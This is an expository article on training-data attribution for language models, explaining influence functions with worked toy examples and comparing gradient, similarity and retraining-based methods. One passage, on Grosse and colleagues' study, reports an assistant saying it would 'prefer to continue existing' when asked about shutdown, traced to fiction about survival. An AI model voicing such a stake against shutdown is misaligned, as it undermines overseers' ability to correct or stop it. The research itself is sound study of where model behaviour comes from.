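The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the document pulls on the weights, and it is usually small if the model already predicts the document well. $\nabla L(q)$ describes how sensitive the answer is to each weight. $H^{-1}$ accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other documents. If many documents strongly constrain the weights in some direction, removing one of them has little effect in that direction.

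For example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, which is its answer in minutes. Of its 100 training pages, 80 give ten minutes and 20 give twelve, and the loss on a page that gives $m$ minutes is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - m)^2$. The average loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean, 10.4 minutes. If the right answer to the query is ten minutes, the loss on the query at that value is $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.4^2 = 0.08$.

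The formula needs three numbers to estimate the effect of removing one "twelve" page. The slope of the query's loss is 10.4 − 10 = 0.4, the slope of the page's loss is 10.4 − 12 = −1.6, and $H$ is 1. The estimate is

$$\frac{1}{100} \times 0.4 \times 1 \times (-1.6) = -0.0064$$

Retraining without the page gives a mean of 10.384 and lowers the loss by 0.0063, so the estimate is close. Removing a "ten" page instead raises the loss by 0.0016, according to both the formula and retraining.

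Suppose only 10 of the 100 pages mention eggs, eight saying ten and two saying twelve, and the other 90 don't depend on this weight. The best answer is still 10.4, but $H$ falls to 0.1 because fewer pages constrain the weight. The estimated effect of removing a "twelve" page is now ten times larger, at −0.064, while the true change is −0.055. A page on a rarely covered subject can therefore have much more influence than a similar page on a popular one.

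Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple statistical model that classified handwritten digits, and its estimates closely matched the results of retraining. They also showed why similarity alone is a poor guide. In a model that distinguished 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise a particular test image as a 7. Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would have counted all the training 7s as helpful.

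### What the formula computes in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neither is generally true of neural networks. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, point out that most curvatures in $H$ tend to be close to zero, so inverting $H$ is numerically unstable. Some are negative, which means the average loss would keep falling if the weights moved further in those directions. In the image classifiers they tested, the most negative curvature was about −5.

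The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant $\lambda$ to every curvature, which stabilises the calculation but changes the scores. In the example with ten egg pages, $\lambda = 0.1$ would raise the curvature from 0.1 to 0.2 and halve the estimated influence to −0.032. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that such remedies shift the formula away from the effect it is supposed to estimate, which is the effect of removing a document.

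Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured the mismatch in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They retrained several kinds of network 20 times each, leaving out a different random example each time, and compared the results with the formula's estimates. For five image classifiers, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss was between −0.08 and 0.12, so there was essentially no agreement. Twenty deletions per model is a small sample, and chance can easily hide the small effect of removing one image, but the formula's estimates matched another target far more closely.

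Most of the mismatch had three sources:

1. Retraining starts again from the original random weights, whereas the formula starts from the trained model.
2. Damping keeps the weights close to their old values, but retraining doesn't.
3. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Continuing to train without an example therefore changes the model partly because it trains for longer.

Treating curves as straight lines and solving the equations approximately introduced much smaller errors into the calculation. In a small language model trained on newspaper text, the third source contributed most. It could well matter for large language models too, since developers rarely train them to a minimum of the loss.

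Bae and colleagues then worked out which question the formula does answer. If $\theta^s$ are the trained weights, it approximates the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

The first term penalises departures from the trained model's predictions on the training examples. The second rewards the model for getting worse at $z$, and the third keeps the weights near their old values. The solution is called the "proximal Bregman response function". The formula estimates how an answer would change if the existing model were made slightly worse at one document while its other behaviour was kept as steady as possible. With this target, the rank correlations for the same five classifiers were between 0.52 and 0.99.

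This is arguably the better question for some purposes. Someone who wants to know which documents support a chatbot's present answer may not care what a different model would have said. But to find out whether the chatbot would have learned the fact anyway, perhaps to decide whether a publisher deserves payment, they would need to know the effect of retraining, which the formula estimates poorly.

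Schioppa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in a different way. Two training runs that differ in the weight of one example diverge, and the influence estimate becomes less accurate as they do, so it is reliable only for a limited number of further training steps. Within that limit the estimates are useful, because a few extra steps on influential examples corrected individual mistakes in models for text and images.

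Unrolled differentiation takes more computation than influence functions and follows the effect of giving an example less weight through every later training step. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum, that influence functions approximate this method when training runs for long enough. The influence-function formula may therefore have a sounder basis than its original derivation suggests.

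### Order and combinations

Even a perfect estimate of each document's influence would leave something out. Suppose the toy layer reads the same three pages in reverse, with the plain egg page first and the rice page last. The error signals become −0.5, 0.75 and 0.125, and the output for the plain egg question changes from −0.375 to 0.25. The answer is now "twelve" instead of "ten", although the training pages are the same. (The toy layer takes very large steps and sees each page only once, which exaggerates the effect.)

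In a more realistic example from *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), material that helps a model learn the concept "dog" early in training may later make it worse at telling a poodle from a terrier. The influence formula uses only the finished weights, so it gives a document the same score whether it appeared first or last in training. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), some researchers instead define influence separately for each appearance of an example at a particular training step. A document that appears three times would then have three scores, and some might be positive and others negative.

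Documents also affect each other's influence. In the example with 100 pages about eggs, removing one "twelve" page lowers the loss by about 0.0064. The estimates for all 20 such pages add up to a fall of 0.128, but the loss starts at only 0.08 and can't go below zero. The total is too large because each estimate assumes that the other 19 pages stay in place.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for this. If $u_S$ is the sum of $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ over all the documents in a group $S$, and $H_q$ is the curvature of the query's loss, the estimated effect of removing the group is

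$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(q)^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\, u_S^\top H_q\, u_S$$

The first term is the ordinary sum. The second includes a contribution from every pair of documents, which is positive when both documents move the answer in the same direction. For the 20 "twelve" pages, $u_S$ is 20 × (−1.6) = −32, so the second term is 0.0512. The corrected estimate is −0.077, close to the true −0.08.

The correction doesn't always work this well. Removing all 80 "ten" pages would move the answer to twelve minutes and raise the loss by 1.92, but the simple sum predicts a rise of 0.128 and the corrected estimate is only 0.179. The correction accounts for the curvature of the query's loss, but it still assumes that the removed pages are a small part of the corpus and that the remaining pages resist change as much as all 100 did.

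Heo and colleagues tested their estimates on statistical models and small neural networks. The estimates tracked the results of removing whole groups of examples and retraining substantially better than simple sums did. The researchers also showed that, in classification, similar examples with the same label tend to be redundant, while similar examples with different labels tend to complement each other because together they help the model locate the boundary between the labels.

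*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that ranking documents by their individual scores and taking the top few ignores interactions between documents. The top few may include several near-copies of one page and omit a page that matters only in combination with another. Corrections for pairs help, but three or more documents can interact as well. Even 100 pages have about $10^{30}$ possible combinations, far too many to score one by one.

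## How are influential documents found, and do the methods agree?

Because nobody can score every combination of documents, most methods score each document separately for a particular answer and then rank them. Some compute the scores from gradients, and others from the model's internal states or from the text alone. Different methods often produce lists that have little in common.

### The gradient pipeline

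Influence methods for language models usually estimate the formula from the previous section, $\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$, with shortcuts to make it affordable. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, follow the usual steps and add shortcuts of their own:

1. Run the model on the question and its answer, and compute the gradient of the answer's loss.
2. Compress this gradient, which has one number per weight, by multiplying it by random matrices. These make it much shorter but roughly preserve the dot products between gradients.
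3. Do the same for every training document, and save the compressed gradients.
4. Estimate the curvature from the saved gradients, and correct for it.
5. Take the dot product of the corrected answer gradient with each document's gradient, and rank the documents by the result.

If $g_q$ and $g_z$ are the compressed gradients of the answer and a document, the score is

$$\text{score}(z, q) = g_q^\top\,(G^\top G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, g_z$$

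Each row of $G$ is one document's gradient, so $G^\top G$ is large in directions where many documents have large gradients, and $\lambda$ is the damping constant. Compression has to come before the curvature correction because the full curvature table for a model with seven billion weights would have 49 billion billion entries.

Correcting for curvature can change the order of the documents. Suppose the answer's gradient is (1, 1), page A's is (3, 0) and page B's is (0, 2). The plain dot products are 3 and 2, so page A ranks first. If the curvature is 9 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the corrected scores are 3/9 = 0.33 and 2, so page B ranks first. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces a loss of safety in models back to their training data, omits the correction on the grounds that it uses only the order of the scores. That may work well enough for its purpose, but omitting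 the correction can change that order.

Step 3 usually takes the most computation. Computing a document's gradient takes the same forward and backward calculations as training on it, so indexing a corpus that a model has read once takes roughly as much computation as the training did. Storing the gradients is the next problem. One layer of GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so its gradient is a table of 2.4 million numbers. Random matrices can shrink this to a table of 96 by 384, or 36,864 numbers. Li and colleagues approximate the smaller table by the product of two lists totaling 480 numbers. Before this change, loading the saved gradients took 96% of the time needed to answer a batch of queries. The shorter lists, together with an estimate of the curvature that takes less computation, reduced the total time from 211 seconds to 7.

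The team's largest test used Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights, and 3.8 million examples from its fine-tuning stage. The index took up at least 334 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). At that rate, an index of three billion documents would take up about 280 terabytes. The team did not test the method on a full pretraining corpus. The method needs both the model's weights and its training documents, but not a record of the training run.

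### Similarity without gradients

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to look for documents that resemble the answer. One version runs the model on each document and saves an internal state, such as the final-layer vector at the last token, then finds the documents whose vectors are closest to the answer's. Another uses a separate embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. Word-overlap methods, such as the BM25 formula from older search engines, need no neural network. BM25 counts the words two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones.

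These methods assume that documents similar to the answer are influential. This is often reasonable, but a page that the model could already predict well changed the model little, even if it closely resembles the answer.

The largest system of this kind is OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI. It searches the full training data of the model OLMo 2 32B, 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, for exact matches with the model's answer. To make the search fast, the team sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. The system can then find a phrase like a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

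Starting at each token in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens that also appears in the corpus, without crossing the end of a sentence. It then multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products. This can favor a short run of rare tokens over a longer run of common ones. For example, three tokens that each make up 0.01% of the corpus have a product of $10^{-12}$, while four that each make up 1% have a product of $10^{-8}$. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's tests, OLMoTrace keeps 23 runs. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents with BM25. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds.

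In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found pages with the same words and gave their web addresses, so a reader can open them and judge whether they are reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. A page could contain those words in a list of common mistakes.

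Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, each of which breaks a match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the paper's own method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

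Matches may also cover the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on OLMo 2 32B's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. A low share is expected because a decision may be just a word or two, but the matches still provide little evidence of where the decision came from.

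### Training on the answer

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual question by asking how the model's predictions on the training documents would change if it had also trained on the answer.

This works in principle because swapping the document and the answer in the influence formula gives the same number. So for small changes, a document's effect on the answer equals the answer's effect on the document. The method, called DABGO, trains one copy of the model for ten steps to make the answer more probable and another for ten steps to make it less probable. In both copies, it limits how much the weights that matter for the rest of the corpus can change. It then measures the loss on each training passage under both copies and ranks the passages by the absolute difference.

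DABGO doesn't compute or store a gradient for each passage, but it has to go through the whole corpus twice for every answer. A gradient index takes longer to build but can then be used for any number of answers. Because DABGO takes the absolute difference, its ranking also mixes passages that support the answer with passages that count against it.

The researchers tried this on small GPT-2-style models they had trained from scratch. Given the prompt "Ancient Rome.", a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts wrote a sentence containing "centered on the city of Rome". DABGO's top passage, from the article *Outline of Ancient Rome*, contained the same phrase. TrackStar, a gradient method, ranked a list of rulers in the British Isles first. DABGO's passage looks more relevant, but that doesn't prove it mattered in training.

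### Testing a ranking by retraining

In the standard test, researchers pick many random subsets of the training data, often 1% each, and retrain the model once without each subset. They predict how much each removal will change the loss on the answer by adding up the method's scores for the removed documents. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. Suppose a method predicts that removing subsets A, B, C and D will raise the loss in that order, from most to least, and the actual order is A, C, B, D. The score is then 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random guesses average 0.

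Li and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small (124 million weights) with about 233,000 training passages and 487 queries. LoGRA and TrackStar are earlier methods that also save compressed gradients. EK-FAC estimates the curvature more closely but recomputes the documents' gradients for each batch of queries.

| Method | Retraining score | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
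| LoRIF, highest-quality setting | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| Gradients without curvature correction | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

Leaving out the curvature correction removed most of the predictive power, and similarity of internal states predicted almost nothing. Even the best method was far from accurate. The test also scores groups of documents, so a method could score well and still rank the wrong document first. In a separate test with 1,024 training examples, the team removed 50 of them one at a time and repeated the training with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's predictions had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA.

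Retraining large models hundreds of times is too expensive, so researchers often use a "tail-patch" test. They train the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked documents and measure how the answer's probability changes. On the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, LoRIF scored 0.99%, LoGRA 0.55% and similarity of internal states 0.14%. The test measures the effect of seeing a document again, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it.

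Berdoz and colleagues used a version of this test that counts changes in either direction. With the ten top-ranked Wikipedia passages, the probability of the answer changed by 78% for DABGO, 57% for BM25, 30% for a text-embedding method and 9% for TrackStar, which was about the same as for random passages. With only the top passage, BM25 produced the largest change, 159%, compared with 134% for DABGO. The test somewhat favours DABGO, because both take small training steps from the finished model. However, the researchers also retrained a model of literary texts without each method's top-ranked passages, and the loss rose most when DABGO's were removed. This check covered only four generated texts.

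TrackStar's poor result is hard to reconcile with its 0.26 in the table above. One reason may be that Berdoz and colleagues ran it without a query-dependent part of its curvature correction. Choices like this can strongly affect the results of published comparisons.

### Following every training step

Part of the error in a retraining test comes from chance differences between training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove this source of error by fixing the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice. The loss on an answer then depends only on the training data. Give each document $i$ a weight $w_i$, where 1 means that it is in the training data and 0 means that it is not. If $f$ is the loss on the answer, removing a set of documents $S$ changes it by approximately

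$$-\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

MAGIC calculates these derivatives exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run, so they include a document's indirect effects on what the model learns from later documents. In the previous section's toy layer, leaving out the rice page affected the plain egg question only indirectly, changing the output from −0.375 to −0.25. If the rice page has weight $w$, that output is $-0.25 - 0.125w$. The derivative is −0.125, so MAGIC would predict the change of 0.125 exactly.

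Real networks come close to a straight line like this for small removals, but don't follow it exactly. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma 2B, which has two billion weights, and removed 1% of the examples, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the true losses. Its predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed up to 20% of the data. Two older methods did no better than guessing, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage because they estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average, not the result of this particular run.

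Each answer requires its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself. One pass can handle a weighted mixture of answers, and Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use this to estimate the scores for many answers from fewer passes. They fine-tuned a model with 92 million weights on 2,048 passages from children's stories and tried to explain 500 predictions. The retraining score was 0.995 with a separate pass for each prediction, but fell to 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50.

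All these results are for fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a whole training run, in which a model with 86 million weights learned arithmetic from scratch alongside ordinary web text. The calculation broke down because its running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as it worked backwards. Over 30,518 steps, that multiplies the derivative by more than $10^{50}$, while the common 32-bit number format goes up only to about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Almost 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the growth made them finite, but the retraining scores were 0.22 and 0.17, close to chance.

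The method did work over short stretches of training, scoring between 0.86 and 0.99 on four stretches of 100 steps each in a model with 152 million weights. A plain gradient dot product, taken at a single point in training, scored close to zero on the same removals. But the method's rankings were specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues trained on the same blocks of text with another random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the new ranking of blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Patterns across whole types of training text did carry over. A near-exact score can therefore identify the passages that affected one particular model over a short period, but different passages might lead to the same answer in another model trained on the same corpus.

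### Twelve methods compared

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods with one another instead of with retraining. Four use gradients, either unmodified, scaled to equal length, adjusted as in the Adam training algorithm, or corrected for curvature. Three use internal states, either the final vector at the last token, the average of the final vectors, or a summary of attention patterns. Two use text-embedding models, and the other three (BM25, TF-IDF and Jaccard similarity) measure shared words.

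The researchers fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on each of five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents, using three measures:

- **Representational alignment** asks whether two methods treat the same pairs of documents as similar. It looks at the vectors behind the scores and runs from 0 to 1.
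- **Functional alignment** is the correlation between the two methods' complete rankings for a given test example, averaged over examples.
- **Cross-method predictability** takes two documents at a time and asks whether the difference in their scores under one method predicts which of them the other method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

Methods from the same family mostly had similar representations, but only the two embedding models also agreed well on complete rankings. Between families, agreement was weak on all three measures. Many pairs within a family had a predictability above 0.75, while the only pairs from different families above 0.65 consisted of a word-overlap method and an embedding model. The methods grouped in much the same way across the base models and tasks tested.

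The curvature-corrected method's complete rankings had almost no correlation with those of the other gradient methods, yet the other methods' scores predicted well which document in a pair it would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. Another possible explanation is that two methods agree on some test examples and reverse each other's order on others, so that the correlations cancel out in the average while the predictability stays high. Kendall's $\tau$, one of the correlation measures they used, is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 0.6 when 80% of pairs are in the same order and −0.6 when only 20% are. The predictability is about 80% in both cases, because the test fits a separate weight for each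 test example and this weight can be negative. If this explanation is right, someone who used one method in place of the other to save computation would sometimes get the ranking in reverse.

By the same arithmetic, a predictability of 0.65 corresponds to a $\tau$ of only about 0.3, positive or negative, so even that threshold is low.

To understand why the methods disagreed, the researchers read 60 sets of top-ranked documents. BM25 often picked documents that shared a prompt template with the test example, such as an instruction to adopt a persona. Gradient and embedding methods more often picked documents with a similar structure or type of response, even when they shared few keywords with the test example. Some lists put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date. Their topics differ, but in both the model departs from simply doing what the user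 asked.

The disagreement doesn't show which family is right. If two methods measure the same quantity and give opposite rankings, at least one is wrong and both could be, but methods from different families may be measuring different things. Even methods that agree could share an error. The study also covers only fine-tuning with small sets of added weights, so the families might agree more or less on pretraining data. If influence means the effect of removing a document from the training data, the retraining results favour gradients with a curvature correction, at least in small models.

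### Supporting documents and influential documents

For many purposes, people mainly want to find a document that states the answer. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces FakeWiki, a benchmark for this task. It has 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things, so a model can't already know the facts in them. The researchers trained nine open models on the text, asked five short questions about each article, and tested whether various methods could find the right article from the model's response.

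The benchmark also contains decoys, which keep an article's topic, name and style but leave out or change the facts needed for the answers. A method that only matches topics should rank a decoy highly. Paraphrases of the original article count as correct. The researchers also disguised the questions in four ways. The table gives the share of cases in which a correct document ranked in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

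| Form of the question | Best text-search method | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones, with a key | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Set inside a role-play scenario | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Rewritten as an indirect question | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The text-search figures are generous because each is the best result from 11 methods for that model and type of question. The trained ranker is a small network that learned to tell real sources from decoys using other FakeWiki articles. It did better in every row, but it needed thousands of examples with known sources, which exist here only because the researchers invented the articles. For indirect questions, it still missed the source more than four times out of five.

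FakeWiki doesn't include a gradient method, and its scores would not show whether such a method measured influence correctly. The models' training text apparently included the decoys. A decoy that never named the founder of an invented town could still have helped a model answer a question about the founder by teaching it the town's name. Removing that decoy might make the answer less likely, yet the benchmark would count ranking it highly as a mistake. Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports the answer, not proof that the document caused it.

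The opposite case, where a document supports the answer but has little influence on it, is probably more common. In the earlier example about boiled eggs, any of the 80 "ten" pages would be a correct result in a search for supporting documents, but removing one barely changed the loss. A person can tell whether a page supports an answer by reading it, but can't judge its influence that way.

Work on "fact tracing" has tried to bring the two tasks together. *TRAK* (2023) defines it as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. Its benchmark is limited to facts that the model gets right only after fine-tuning on a known set of texts, which excludes facts learned in earlier training. But if several of the new texts state the same fact, the model might have learned it just as well with any one of them removed.

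## Which documents turn out to matter, and does any single one?

Until 2023, researchers had applied influence functions only to networks with up to about 300 million weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights and found that larger models drew on different kinds of text than smaller ones.

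In one test case, a user asks an AI assistant whether it consents to being shut down, and it replies that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential texts shared little with the reply beyond short phrases. One was a news article about a government that had lost its majority and so had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the top texts included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert, and an account of life with chronic illness. These texts share few words with the reply, but Grosse and colleagues see a wish to go on living or operating in all of them. They suggest that the assistant was imitating such texts rather than planning for its own survival.

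Word order mattered more than the researchers expected. A training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was flipped, the text's influence fell to almost zero. This fits the reversal curse. For example, a page that names Oasis before the Boardwalk club would have little influence on a model's answer when asked which band first played there.

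A few texts had much more influence than the rest, but most of the total came from the many others that each had a little, so the researchers doubt that typical answers come from memorising a handful of passages. However, they could search only a fraction of the corpus and may have missed more influential texts. Their analysis also left out the attention weights and the fine-tuning stage, even though a fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply about shutdown.

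### Procedures for maths, particular pages for facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare how two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, answer factual questions and simple maths problems. They gave each model 40 questions of each kind, then ranked 5 million passages sampled from the pretraining data (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each answer.

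For maths problems of the same type, a passage that influenced one answer tended to influence the others to a similar degree. For most factual questions, a passage's influence on one answer was unrelated to its influence on the others. This makes sense if a page that explains how to calculate a slope helps with every slope problem, while a page about Mount Everest helps with only one or two questions. The top 100 passages included a method for calculating slopes, in code or mathematical notation, for all 20 slope problems with the larger model and for 16 of the 20 with the smaller one.

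The researchers also searched the top 500 passages for the answers themselves. They found them for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the maths problems, they found answers twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. A search of part of the sample did find answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems in lower-ranked passages, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

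Individual passages also had less influence on maths answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures they had learned from many documents rather than retrieving solutions.

In the larger model, however, the top passages accounted for a bigger share of the total influence for maths than for facts, although a broad procedure might be expected to spread influence more evenly. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also say the result could be noise. The sample might also have missed the passages that matter most for maths because they are so rare. The researchers think this unlikely, because subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are not rare and the influential passages they found were plainly relevant.

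### Why a page that states a fact may not rank first

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) avoided the sampling problem by searching all of their model's training data. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on the English part of C4, a collection of web text, and built an 87-terabyte index of all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens). They compared their gradient method, TrackStar, with BM25 and a text-embedding method called Gecko on 5,415 facts.

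| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability after one more training step on a top-ten passage |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Text search was better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. Better text search would not have closed this gap. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, an extra training step on a sentence known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar selected.

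Some of TrackStar's top passages can support an answer without stating it. The model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. When asked for the native language of a man called van Sheltema, the model could draw on a passage saying he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages made the answer more likely in general: 62% of passages in the top ten contained at least part of the answer's name. A few were irrelevant, such as a podcast about comics that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

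The method of measurement also creates part of the gap, because gradients are small for text that the finished model already predicts well. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare the usual loss with an alternative based on odds. If $p$ is the probability of the right token, then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L} = (1-p)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{odds}}$$

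Suppose a page says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 99% there. The usual gradient for that token is then a hundredth of the odds gradient. The page's score comes mostly from its other words, which may have nothing to do with Curie's birthplace.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each one. In one case, changing the loss moved a correct document from 582nd place out of 1,000 to first. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the correct documents, depending on the method and data. On an existing set of real facts, rankings made with the new loss also predicted the effects of retraining better.

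So Chang and colleagues probably overestimated the gap. Their test of influence has the same weakness as the scores, because an extra training step on a page changes little if the model already predicts its key words. The maths results share this weakness. A passage containing "7 − 4 = 3" would rank low for a model that already predicts the 3 confidently, even if the model learned to subtract from passages like it. The absence of worked answers is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, though the evidence that procedures matter still stands.

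Chang and colleagues also trained models with 154 million and 1 billion weights. As models grew and read more text, the passages TrackStar ranked highest were more likely to state the fact. Grosse and colleagues, however, found that influential texts were more abstractly related to the answer in larger models. Both results could come from larger models relying less on shared words and more on shared meaning. The closest match in meaning for a question of fact is usually a page that states the fact, while for a plea not to be shut down it may be a scene from a novel.

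### Scoring regions of a corpus

Scores for single documents are noisy, so Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues averaged them over large groups in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026). They divided the pretraining data of Olmo 3 7B into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and took up to 10,000 documents from each. They used TrackStar to score these 5.7 million documents against four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning. The other two are sets of knowledge questions, one on social science and one on science and technology.

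The helpful regions for SocialIQA differed from those for the other three benchmarks. Across the 576 bins, SocialIQA's scores correlated with those of any other benchmark at 0.22 at most, while the other three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. The helpful regions for those three were mostly documentation and technical text. SocialIQA's highest-scoring bin, by a wide margin, combined literature with customer support. Its documents are short and full of dialogue and words like "I" and "you". The same bin had negative scores for the other three benchmarks.

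A bin's score describes its average document, not the bin's total contribution. The largest bin in the corpus is over 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a small bin can score highly while contributing little to the model overall.

To check the scores, the researchers used unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose what it learned from chosen documents. For each topic, they had the model unlearn either the highest-scoring documents or random ones. Matlin and colleagues report the typical difference in lost accuracy:

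| Benchmark | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning high-scoring documents |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 points |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 points |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points |

The map of helpful regions is well supported for only one of the four benchmarks, SocialIQA. The results for the two knowledge benchmarks are close to zero, and for ARC-Challenge random documents did slightly more damage than high-scoring ones. The researchers also found selective damage in two other open models, but the maps differed from corpus to corpus.

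### Past influence and future use

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, argues that attribution should be judged by how well it helps developers choose what to train on next. Past influence alone is a poor guide to that choice. The pages that taught a model to add may no longer help it, and a text that had no effect earlier may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites.

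They therefore want researchers to look for the property that made certain documents influential, turn it into a rule for selecting text, and test the rule on new data. They write that their position would fail if such rules did no better than less compute-intensive ways of selecting text, given the same total compute, including the compute used to find the rules. They report no such test.

An influence ranking can be a poor guide to which documents to remove. Coalson and co-workers traced toxic language in a small model to its training documents. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%, and removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. Much of the influence signal had come from common words and from isolated odd tokens in harmless documents. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised only small clusters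 of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

Usefulness is a sensible test for a developer but less suited to someone who wants to know where one answer came from, because a rule can improve the next model without identifying the documents behind anything the current model wrote.

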